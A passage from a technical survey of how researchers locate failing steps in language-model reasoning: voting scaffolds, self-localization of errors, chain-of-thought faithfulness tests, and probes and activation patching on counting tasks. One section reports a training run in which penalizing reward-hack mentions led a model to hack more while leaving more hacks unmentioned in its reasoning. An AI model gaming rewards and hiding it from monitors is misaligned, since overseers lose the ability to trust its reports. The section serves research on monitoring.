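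| Model | Checkers per side | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

LEAD raised the largest puzzle that o4-mini could usually solve from 11 checkers per side to 13. With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 14 or 16 checkers per side, but it solved only 20% of attempts with 13 and none with 15. A constant error rate wouldn't explain this pattern, because it would make larger puzzles steadily harder. At size 16, voting raised the success rate from 4% to 96%, which suggests that the errors varied between attempts, since voting can remove such errors. At size 15, voting made no difference, which is what a few hard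 steps would produce.

LEAD's gains come from a single puzzle with a supplied strategy, and it generates eight moves for every one it uses. It also depends on the model getting a hard step right from a nearby starting point. If every starting point leads to the same wrong board, the extra votes will add support for that board.

### Other models and other kinds of answer

Outside puzzles, when a vote is wrong, often none of the responses has the correct answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition-mathematics questions and took a vote over 16 responses each time. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge of those responses would have failed in the other 57%.

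Ma and Zhang then collected eight more responses and replaced the original answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything, and never did when at least seven of the eight had to agree. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When six of eight programs had to agree, this corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and introduced no new errors. Writing a program makes the model express its solution in a different form, which may help it avoid repeating some mistakes, but Ma and Zhang did not test whether running the code caused the improvement.

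LEAD's developers suggest using a second model as an alternative, which could help if the hard steps differ between models. In Ma and Zhang's test, help from a stronger model corrected up to 9 wrong answers per 100 cases. But no combination clearly beat the stronger model on its own, even when that model had only eight responses, and the weaker model's vote was mostly a hindrance.

Different models can also make the same mistake. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so some agreement is inevitable. Still, models may well share a misconception about a law more often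 than they lose the same checker from a long row, and a designer can't assume that a second model will make different mistakes.

A scaffold also has to notice that a step is hard before sending it to another model. The researchers knew the right answer to every step in the puzzles, but on a new problem a program has only the votes. A vote that takes unusually long to settle, like the one at step 10,241, is a useful warning. But there is no such warning if a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, because a lead of three then takes about 3.3 votes on average, the same as when the model is right 95% of the time.

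## Finding the faulty step from the written record

A vote can settle quickly on a wrong answer with no sign of error, but the scaffold still has the trace, the written record of all the steps in one attempt. A developer can search it for the step where the reasoning went wrong. Outside puzzles there is usually no answer key, so a person or another model call has to read the steps and judge them.

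### Naming the first faulty thought

Suppose a model writes three thoughts about Henry's bicycle trip:

1. The first stop is at mile 20.
2. The second stop is 15 miles further on, at mile 35.
3. The stops are 35 − 20 = 15 miles apart.

The mistake is in thought 2, which measures the 15 miles from the first stop instead of from the end of the trip. The arithmetic in thought 3 is correct. If a program discards only thought 3, the mistake stays in the prompt and the model will probably arrive at 15 again. The program has to go back to thought 1.

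Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, built a scaffold called Thought-ICS that does this in a loop:

1. The model writes a solution one thought at a time. Each thought may do only one thing, such as a single calculation or deduction.
2. A check decides whether the final answer is right. If it is, the program stops.
3. If not, the model reads its own numbered thoughts and names the first one that doesn't follow from the problem and the earlier thoughts.
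4. The program goes back to the thought before that one, the model writes a new continuation, and the loop returns to the check.

The experiments covered eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of questions on mathematics, science and common sense. In the main experiment, an oracle compared the model's answer with the correct one, so the model was told that its answer was wrong but not which step was at fault. Self-correction then improved results by 15% to 31%, depending on the model.

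Some of that gain comes from having several tries and an oracle that stops at the right one, but the comparison condition had the same advantage. It used the same initial solutions, joined into one continuous text, and the model had to quote the faulty passage instead of giving its number. Thought-ICS corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions. Better first attempts can't explain the difference, since the initial solutions were the same. Numbered steps seem to make an error easier to point to.

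To measure how well the models found their errors, Samanta and colleagues had three Claude models mark the first faulty step in each solution. They used the step that at least two of them chose, or the median if all three disagreed. By this standard, the text that the program kept was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases with numbered thoughts, depending on the model, and in 17% to 67% with continuous text. New continuations were 2.7 times as likely to be correct when they started from error-free text.

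The standard consists of model judgments, and all three Claude models agreed only 68% of the time. A model could also keep its text free of errors by always naming the first thought, but the larger models' choices clustered around the marked step. The factor of 2.7 may overstate the benefit of finding the right step, because errors that are easy to find may also be easy to fix.

The method is weakest without an oracle, when the model has to judge its own answer. Across all checks, the models flagged 75.7% of the wrong answers and left 74.9% of the right ones alone. The loop ended up correcting 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and spoiling 3.9% of the initially right ones. At these rates, it raises accuracy only if the model initially gets fewer than about 73% of questions right. If the model gets 50 of 100 questions right, the loop corrects about five answers and spoils two, but if it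 gets 90 right, the loop corrects one and spoils three or four. These rates are averages, and a stronger model may well do better.

More rounds didn't improve the models' judgement, because the models became worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop. Samanta and colleagues had more success with a version that passes the model's criticism to its next attempt. For models with at least 14 billion parameters, this version matched or beat two earlier methods that rewrite the whole answer.

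### Supplying part of the solution

Another way to find the faulty step is to experiment by supplying the correct result of a step and seeing whether the model can then finish. Wang, Ma and colleagues had earlier supplied all the intermediate answers at once, while *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) adds them one at a time.

A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, first splits the problem into steps and works out the answer to each. The program then gives the tested model the first answer, the first two, and so on. The measure of difficulty is

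k = the smallest j for which the model succeeds with the first j answers supplied

If k is 0, the model needs no help. Some problems remain unsolved even when the model has every answer except the last.

One example is a GSM8K problem about Janet, who has 16 eggs a day, uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for baking, and sells the rest for $2 each.

| Supplied | Left for the model to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
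| Nothing | 3 + 4 = 7, then 16 − 7 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18 | wrong |
| 7 eggs used | 16 − 7 = 9, then 9 × 2 = 18 | wrong |
| 7 eggs used, 9 left | 9 × 2 = 18 | right |

Here k = 2. An and colleagues conclude that the model can multiply but can't combine subtraction with multiplication. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the model might fail at this subtraction even by itself, or it might have succeeded if given only the second answer, which the program never tries. An and colleagues acknowledge that adding help cumulatively makes it harder to attribute a failure to a single skill.

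To check that the supplied values were what helped, they replaced the values with uninformative text, and accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%. The remaining 12% suggests that changing the prompt's wording is sometimes enough to turn a failure into a success.

The method is most useful for comparing models with similar scores. On a set of problems about dates and times, Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.8% and Granite-3.3-8B scored 32.5%. But 65 of the problems involved finding overlapping periods and counting the meeting slots in them. Even with the most help available, the Qwen model couldn't solve 15 of these, compared with 5 for the Granite model. The larger Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 22% of the time when given only the overlaps, and 44% when given the slot counts as well. Training this model only to find overlaps would therefore probably leave many of these problems unsolved.

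Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, instead remove help in stages. They used 2,417 questions that each combine two to four facts. For each question, a model has to produce a graph whose nodes each contain a sub-question, its answer and the supporting paragraphs. A link means that one sub-question needs the answer to another. The model first receives everything except the links, and in the last stage only the question and the paragraphs. The table shows the most common error for three of the nine models, with the share of graphs affected.

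| The model receives | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions, answers and paragraphs | link skips a step, 19.2% | link skips a step, 2.8% | link skips a step, 1.3% |
| Sub-questions and paragraphs | wrong answer and evidence, 23.7% | wrong answer and evidence, 24.2% | wrong answer and evidence, 18.6% |
| Question and paragraphs | too few steps, 34.7% | wrong links between steps, 17.5% | wrong evidence, 18.7% |

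As models receive less help, their main problem shifts from the links to the individual answers, and then, for most models, to the decomposition. This shift is partly due to the design, because a model that receives all the answers can only get the links wrong. The error rates are more informative, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never made a linking error when linking was the whole task. A developer would therefore gain little by working on linking alone. In the last stage, the most common error for eight of the nine models was either leaving out steps or linking them wrongly.

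Models that did well on one part of the task didn't always do well on another. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B for links in the first stage (0.985 against 0.899, out of 1) but lower for answers in the second (0.419 against 0.625). The answer score counts the words an answer shares with the reference, so it may be unfair to models that write long answers.

Liu and colleagues also used disagreement between samples to look for the faulty step. They gave Llama 3.1 70B each sub-question along with the answers it depends on, sampled ten answers, and ranked the intermediate steps from least to most consistent. When the final answer was wrong, the least consistent step was the first faulty one 70% of the time. With so few steps to choose from, a random guess would often be right too. Like a vote, the method fails on a step where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

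### Following dependencies through a long trace

Both these experiments need a reference solution that is already divided into steps. A reasoning model's trace is messier, with sometimes over a hundred steps that can include repeated checks and abandoned ideas. A step can also look fine in isolation but contradict a much earlier assumption.

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks what a model has established at each point. A language model reads each step and labels it as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a case or ruling one out. Ordinary code then updates a tree of results. The tasks are logic puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning problems, so the code also includes their rules and can check whether a result follows and whether a branch can still lead to a solution.

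In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B considered two cases from step 66 onwards. At step 86 it dropped the second case, which could still have worked. At steps 87 and 88 it rederived a result from step 68 in different words. Step 90 contradicted the assumption behind the first case. Step 112 correctly ruled out the first case, so the change of direction at step 113 was justified. A search for phrases that signal a change of direction flags both step 86 and step 113, but of these only step 86 is a mistake.

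Four researchers reviewed the flagged steps. For deductions that don't follow from what came before, they confirmed 78% of the steps flagged by ARBOR and 9% of those flagged by a process reward model. For lines of reasoning that the language model abandons too early, they confirmed 32% of ARBOR's flags and 27% of those from the phrase search.

The kind of mistake in a step also helps predict how much harm it does. The table's second column gives the typical share of an attempt's tokens spent on the consequences of the mistake. The third compares the odds of a wrong answer in attempts with the mistake to the odds in attempts of the same length without it.

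| Mistake | Tokens spent on its consequences | Odds of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Derives a result that doesn't follow | 2.6% | 2.90 times |
| Rejects a hypothesis that could still work | 37.5% | 0.87 times |
| Abandons a hypothesis that could still work | 20.8% | 1.07 times |
| Derives the same result again | 0.3% | 0.98 times |

False deductions use few tokens but often end up in the answer, and the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of them. Wrongly rejecting a good idea wastes more than a third of the attempt, but the model usually reaches the answer another way. These findings are associations, and harder puzzles may produce both more mistakes and more wrong answers.

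Li and colleagues developed ARBOR on a single family of models. It works because its code contains the rules of the puzzle, but nobody can write code that decides whether a line of reasoning about a science question could still succeed. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a small Llama model to label pairs of steps by whether the later one depends on the earlier one. The paper then trains a neural network to assess the reasoning from the shape of the resulting graph, without using the text.

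The shape was mildly informative. For three reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the network correctly predicted whether the final answer was right 65% to 71% of the time, compared with 58% to 66% for a simple statistical baseline. Wrong answers were more common when a step in the middle of the trace combined many earlier lines of reasoning. This is consistent with GPT-3.5's trouble merging sorted lists, though Banfi and colleagues caution that such steps needn't be the cause of the error. When classifying individual steps, the network recognised 66.5% of the redundant ones but only 7.9% of those containing a false claim or calculation. Redundancy affects the graph because it depends on how a step relates to others, but a wrong number leaves the graph unchanged.

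Reading the text as well doesn't entirely solve this. In *REASONINGLENS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold in which language models audit long traces using a memory and external tools. They used GPT-5.4 to plant errors in clean traces and kept 130 that passed manual review. Depending on the auditing model, the scaffold found 82% to 89% of the passages with needless repetition or checking, but only 26% to 48% of the logical errors, such as contradictions and conclusions that don't follow.

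### Did the model use the step?

Even a correctly identified mistake may not have affected the final answer. An edge in Banfi and colleagues' graphs is only a second model's assessment of what the first model's text depends on, so it is no better evidence that the first model used the earlier thought than an edge in Graph of Thoughts is. To test whether the model used it, a researcher has to change the thought and see whether the answer changes.

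Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), mostly at Anthropic, ran such tests on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, they examined whether splitting a question makes written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model reaches its answer. They compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The first was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model wrote sub-questions and answered them in a single response. In the third, a separate call answered each sub-question without seeing the original question, and a last call combined the answers.

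They measured faithfulness in three ways:

- In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step and had the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first step, the later steps probably had little influence on it.
- In the corruption test, they put a mistake into one step, had the model write the rest of the reasoning from there, and counted how often the final answer changed.
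- In the suggestion test, the user's message mentioned a wrong answer as probably correct. The reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so any loss of accuracy came from an influence that the trace doesn't show.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one response | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score (higher means the answer depends on more of the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
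| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The model gave the same answer nine times out of ten even with a mistake planted in its chain of thought. A developer who found a mistake like that in a trace could easily blame it for an answer the model would have given anyway. But the result doesn't prove that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning, because the model wrote the rest of the chain after the mistake and may have corrected the error in some cases.

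Most of the improvement on the corruption test came from writing the reasoning as questions and answers, since separate calls raised the figure only from 28.7% to 33.6%. Separate calls mattered much more in the other two tests. One likely reason is that a call containing only "When was the band Paramore formed?" doesn't indicate which answer the user prefers.

Answering sub-questions in separate calls lowered accuracy by 4.2 points relative to a chain of thought. Some sub-questions left out information needed to answer them, and the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable question instead of rewording it. There may also be a more basic trade-off, since a mistake in any step does more damage when the final answer actually depends on every step. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that training a model to split questions might reduce the loss. They tested only one model, which is now very old,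 so their tests will probably stay useful longer than the percentages.

Tests of this kind also assume that the model accepts the edited reasoning as its own. If it noticed the edit, it might respond to the tampering rather than the content. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, checked this with four recent reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model. They edited half of the chains and warned the models that an edit was possible. The models were usually only slightly better at identifying edited chains than the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the second half of a chain was missing, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than chance. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

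That supports using editing tests on these models. The question remains open for the leading commercial models, whose interfaces don't let researchers insert reasoning.

Napa and colleagues also told the models how one step had been changed and asked them to find it. On general knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant extra step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. When a step had been removed or paraphrased, they found the place only a few percent of the time. Thought-ICS has the model look for the first step that doesn't follow, so it should work better for a false statement like Henry's mile 35 than for an omission. The deletions in this test were artificial, but omissions were also the most frequent error when Llama 3.1 70B decomposed questions without help.

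### A penalty that changed the record

Training can change how a model's written reasoning relates to its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways of getting a high score in training without doing the task properly.

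Cheng (2026) quotes the measurements in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's text, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring only the words would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of its hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

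These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's solutions. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence, though from only two runs, that pressure on the reasoning text, and not training in general, taught the model to mention its shortcuts less often. Even at the end of the first run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning was still worthwhile.

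If a developer trains a model on an evaluator's scores of its written steps, or on the traces that passed a filter, the model may learn to write steps that score well, whether or not its reasoning improves. A scaffold that only filters responses, as MAKER does, doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have this effect.

How far a model can control its reasoning text also matters. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still shows more control over its chain of thought than any current model on the CoTControl benchmark, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A developer who relies on traces from a new model may likewise not know how much control the model has over them.

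### Predicting a failure without explaining it

With a good record, a developer can often find where a solution went wrong and count how often it goes wrong there. Sometimes the developer can also tell in advance when a failure is likely. Li and colleagues collected steps at which Qwen3-8B made a particular mistake, matched them with steps at which it could have made the same mistake but didn't, and trained a classifier on the tree just before each step.

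On the Game of 24, the classifier did best at predicting when the model would abandon a hypothesis that could still work. Given one step where this happened and one where it didn't, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time. A version given only the type and position of the preceding steps did so 81% of the time. The most useful predictor was whether the model had checked its current result. For predicting deductions that don't follow, the figures were 78% and 71%. Most predictions were less accurate on the logic puzzles and planning problems.

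A developer could use such a clue without understanding it, for example by having the scaffold prompt the model to do a check before moving on. Li and colleagues propose interventions of this kind but haven't tested them. The prompt might not help, because something that never appears in the text may cause the model both to skip the check and to abandon the hypothesis. Li and colleagues say that their labels are not "ground truth about why a model reasons as it does".

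Editing the text gives stronger evidence of cause, because the researcher changes one thing and observes the effect. If a planted error in thought 2 changes the answer, the answer depends on thought 2. But the experiment doesn't show how the model got from thought 2 to the answer, or why it wrote "15 miles further on". Radhakrishnan and colleagues had no independent record of their model's reasoning to compare with the text, and said tools for studying its internal computations might change their conclusions.

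## Examining the model's internal computation during a step

When a model used a wrong value, Panda and colleagues' arithmetic tests couldn't show whether it had lost the right one or still held it. Researchers with access to the model's weights can sometimes find out by recording and changing its hidden states during a call.

Most of this work examines single calls in which the model does a task that only resembles a scaffold step, such as looking up an earlier value or counting the items in a list. So far, only a few studies of agents examine the model's internal computation during calls in a multi-call scaffold.

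### Reading a value with a probe

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, used prompts that assign values to two keys and then ask for the first one:

`KEY1 = [apple]` … `KEY2 = [banana]` … `What is KEY1? KEY1 = [`

The dots stand for filler, often 256 tokens each time. The right next token is "apple", but suppose the model outputs "banana". A probe can test whether the hidden state still contains the right word:

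1. Run many prompts of this kind with different words, and save the hidden state at the last position, just before the model answers.
2. Label each saved state with the right word for that prompt, whatever the model answered.
3. On half of the prompts, train a linear classifier to predict the word from the state.
4. Test it on the other half, looking only at prompts where the model chose the wrong word.

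For each possible word v, the classifier computes

score(v) = w_v · h + b_v

where h is the hidden state and w_v and b_v are numbers learned in training. It picks the word with the highest score. There are about 50 possible words here, so guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

If the probe does much better than that, the hidden state contains information about the right word, but the model may not use it. A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with the answer. In a list of identical words, for example, the count rises with the length of the prompt, so a probe trained to read the count may be reading the length.

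### Removing or replacing part of the computation

To find out whether a part of the model affects the answer, a researcher has to change that part. The simplest way is ablation, which means running the same prompt again with the output of one attention head or layer set to zero, or to its average over other prompts.

Karim and colleagues did this with a small Gemma model on a harder version of the task, in which one key receives three values in turn and the question asks for the first. Removing one head in layer 25 raised the right word's score by 0.51 relative to its main rival, so that head had been pushing the model away from the right answer. Removing a head in layer 22 lowered the relative score by 0.32.

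Ablating a component by setting its output to zero can disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the task, so the resulting damage alone doesn't show what the component contributes. A careful experiment compares that damage with the damage from removing random heads.

Activation patching is more specific because it replaces an output with one from a run that went well:

1. In the clean run, the filler is random and the model answers "apple". Suppose "apple" scores 4 points more than "banana".
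2. In the corrupt run, the keys and values are the same and in the same positions, but the filler contains "banana" many times. Now "apple" scores 2 points less than "banana".
3. Run the corrupt prompt again, but replace the output of one component with the output saved from the clean run.
4. Measure the new difference, m_patched, and compute how much of the loss the patch restored:

restoration = (m_patched − m_corrupt) / (m_clean − m_corrupt)

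If "apple" now leads by 1, the restoration is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A value of 1 means the patch restored the whole difference, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it put "apple" even further behind.

If a patch restores the answer, that is good evidence that the copied values matter, but a failed patch is weaker evidence that they don't, because other parts of the model may still carry the wrong value. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) gives an example from a three-layer model trained to do arithmetic in six internal vectors instead of written steps. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the model has to compute 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which is 16 modulo 50.

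A probe could read the intermediate result from all six vectors. But when Liang and Pan changed the second input and patched in values from a clean run, patching restored the answer only at the start of the computation and at the first two vectors. In another test, where the answer position could draw on only one vector at a time, the third and fourth vectors also carried enough information to recover most of the accuracy. Patching those two probably failed because the other vectors still held the wrong result.

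### Two ways to miss a value in the prompt

Karim and colleagues define a procedural hallucination as a wrong answer to a question whose right answer follows unambiguously from the prompt. It differs from an invented citation or date because the question requires no outside knowledge. In their introductory example, a model keeps a running count of the letter "r" in "strawberry". With a longer trace, the model wrote every letter and running count correctly, then gave 6 or 8 as the final answer instead of 3.

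In the key tasks, the roughly 50 words that could be a value are the candidates. The model can fail by outputting something that isn't a candidate at all, such as a punctuation mark, or by outputting the wrong candidate. Two differences between token scores (logits) separate these failures:

gate margin = highest score of any candidate − highest score of any other token

value margin = score of the right candidate − highest score of any other candidate

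With made-up scores, and assuming that all other candidates score lower, the cases look like this:

| "apple" | "banana" | Best non-candidate | Gate margin | Value margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | right answer |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 3 | −2 | wrong candidate |
| 8 | 6 | 9 | −1 | 2 | no candidate |

In the last row, "apple" scores higher than every other candidate, but the model still outputs something else. This happened with Qwen2.5-3B in one variant of the task, where the right value was the highest-scoring candidate in 91% of trials but the model output it in only 24%.

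Computing the margins requires only token scores, so a developer can also do it through a commercial API that returns enough of them. A scaffold that logs only text would record a wrong word or a stray symbol, but not how close the right word's score was.

When the filler repeated the competing word, most errors were wrong candidates (65% for Qwen2.5-3B with two keys and 256 tokens of filler). The main type of error depends on the filler, although Karim and colleagues present wrong candidates as the main failure in hard cases. When the filler was a single repeated token, 79% of the same model's errors contained no candidate, rising to 100% at 1,024 tokens.

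### A value that is present but not used

The probe results are for Qwen2.5-3B, on trials where it output the wrong candidate:

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy on all trials | Probe's accuracy on wrong-candidate trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39.0% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0% | 12.4% |

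All four results are well above the 2% expected from guessing, and 74% is the highest. In the first row, the probe recovered the right word only 8% of the time halfway through the network, so most of the readable information reached the answer position in the later layers. When the probe failed, the value may have been missing, or the model may have stored it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

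Karim and colleagues also express the gap in terms of information. Let V be the right value, H the hidden state and Y the candidate that the model ranks highest. The mutual information I(V; H) measures how much the hidden state reveals about the right value, and I(V; Y) how much the model's choice reveals about it. The routing efficiency is

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

It lies between 0 and 1, because the model computes its choice from the hidden state and can't add information about V. A value near 0 means the answer is available but the model hardly uses it. With 50 equally likely words, complete information would be ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. In the first row of the table, the model's choices revealed at least 0.45 nats, and applying the same formula to the probe's accuracy gives 2.32. The second figure is a rough guide, since it covers only trials where the model was wrong.

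Patching then gives some idea of where the value gets lost. Karim and colleagues patched the late layers of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using about 160 pairs of runs per model. They concluded that late attention layers restore the right value while late feed-forward layers corrupt it. In Gemma's last layer, for example, patching the attention output restored 36% of the difference between right and wrong words, while patching the feed-forward output had an effect of −19%.

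However, some late feed-forward layers in Qwen had small positive effects, as did Llama's last one. The negative effects mean that the feed-forward output from the clean run supported the right word less than the output it replaced. They don't quite show that feed-forward layers cause the error, because if a layer had been corrupting the value in the corrupt run, replacing its output with a clean one should have helped. Removing the layer in the corrupt run would be a more direct test.

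These experiments used small open models and mostly artificial prompts. Karim and colleagues also tried a more natural note-reading task on models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, but they did not use probes or patching there. They leave open whether the same mechanisms explain errors in long documents. Many scaffold steps also require a model to look up an earlier value. In the last call of least-to-most prompting, for example, the model has to find the answers to earlier subproblems in its prompt. The experiments show how such a step could fail even when the right value is in the prompt and in the hidden state, but none of them used a least-to-most prompt.

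### Attention heads that fetch the next item

Counting has become a popular subject for this kind of research because the researcher knows the correct running count at every point. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered records through a long text and had models count them, either by giving the number immediately or by first writing a chain of thought that lists the records.

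Certain attention heads attend to many records at once just before the answer when the model doesn't use a chain of thought, while with a chain of thought, certain heads attend mainly to the record the model is about to list. Shan and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention went to that upcoming record, then removed the 128 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B and the 6 highest-scoring in Gemma 4 E4B. The table shows the increase in failure rates compared with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers.

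| Failure | Heads removed | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next record is wrong | High-scoring | +60 points | +80 points |
| Next record is wrong | Random | +10 points | +7 points |
| Final count is wrong | High-scoring | +100 points | +100 points |
| Final count is wrong | Random | +37 points | +57 points |

The next-record results are clearer evidence than the final counts. Removing random heads also made many final counts wrong, probably because the heads stayed off for every later token, so any damage could build up.

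The heads need a signal for which record comes next. Shan and colleagues tested this with traces that didn't number the records. For example, they took the hidden states from the end of the fourth listed record and patched them in at the end of the third. Normally the model would list record 4 next. After the patch, it usually skipped to record 5, as if it had already listed record 4. Across several positions, Qwen skipped this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, compared with 0 and 2 when the patch came from the same position. After nearly all of these skips, the model continued from the new place without another patch.

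The patched states contain both a count and the content of a record, so the model may be following an internal counter or continuing from the last record it seems to have listed. Either way, the result shows that the hidden states help control the next step.

The final number depended strongly on the written list. When Shan and colleagues erased the internal representations of the original records just before the answer, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, but it fell to 1% and 15% when they erased those of the list in the chain of thought. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests, by contrast, planting a mistake in a chain of thought rarely changed the answer. How much an answer depends on the written reasoning therefore varies between tasks.

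Listing records one by one resembles task decomposition, but the model does it in one call with the whole text in view. A scaffold would probably send parts of the text to separate calls and add up the results. Shan and colleagues mention work closer to that arrangement by Hasani and colleagues, also from 2026. It examines how models combine partial counts when the input is already divided into parts.

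### A count that never reaches the answer

Models that answer immediately can fail on much simpler lists. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list containing the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. Llama 3.2 1B always answered 8.

A probe could read the count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to hidden states from earlier layers. This roughly shows which token the model would output if it stopped there. The leading number was 12 before layer 14 and after that layer's attention step, then changed to 8 after its feed-forward step. The same change from 12 to 8 occurred for other lists of 8 to 15 words that Venkatesh tested.

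Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and a late feed-forward block overwrites it. The ablation only partly supports this, because removing the block changed some answers but corrected none of the wrong ones. The model still answered 8 for lists of 9 to 11 words and switched to 16 for lists of 12 and 15. In the larger Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the output of a similar block with an average from another task gave the right answer for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, but not for 10, 12 or 15.

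The probe result is also uncertain because Venkatesh trained the probe on 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15. The count and the prompt length rose together, so the probe could have read either. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) separated the two by mixing the target item with others. In six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, probes could read the count and the total length independently, which makes it more plausible that models represent a count.

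Dai and Fan also changed the count that a probe could read from the hidden state at the last position, and the answer stayed the same almost every time in all six models. Copying the entire final-layer state from another prompt did transfer the start of that prompt's answer. The answer therefore depended on the state, but not on the part the probe read.

Dai and Fan got more promising results by shifting the count earlier in the computation, at the position of every list item and starting in the middle layers. In three of the six models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift, while the other three didn't respond. The three models that responded seem to gather the count from across the list before they prepare the answer at the last position, by which time it is too late to edit the readable count.

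### List-counting errors with several causes

If all models failed to count for the same reason, they should make similar mistakes on the same lists. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven models 1,300 identical prompts with lists of 3 to 15 items, and the mistakes were quite different:

- Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B often gave a nearby even number when the right answer was odd. In one comparison, the Qwen model was right for every list of 10 items but only 5% of the lists of 11.
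- OLMo 2 32B kept returning to a few medium-sized numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11.
- When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on lists of common words, its answer was too low 99% of the time.

All seven models did better on lists of random letters and digits, even though these contained about four times as many tokens per item in the longest lists. This is evidence against the common explanation that models lose track because the tokenizer splits words into several tokens. The random strings were also easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't rule out every problem with the input.

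When a model was wrong, a probe still recovered the right count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. As with the missing values in Karim and colleagues' task, much of the failure seems to happen after the model has formed a usable representation.

Different models may make the same mistake for different reasons. Ait Hou and colleagues found a late feed-forward layer in Qwen that seemed to push odd answers towards even ones, and reversed its output at half strength. This corrected about 20% to 25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of error. Another intervention, which shifted the hidden state directly, affected all three models but also caused errors on even lengths. These results are good evidence that the models don't share one simple fault in a late layer, but they don't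 identify the cause in each model.

This matters for the hard steps in Checkers Jumping, where models wrote the wrong number of checkers in a long row. The list experiments suggest that two models could fail there for different reasons, or that a model could have the right count internally and still write the wrong board. Nobody has examined the hidden states behind those boards, so it is still unknown whether either happened.

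### Losing count while following a long chain

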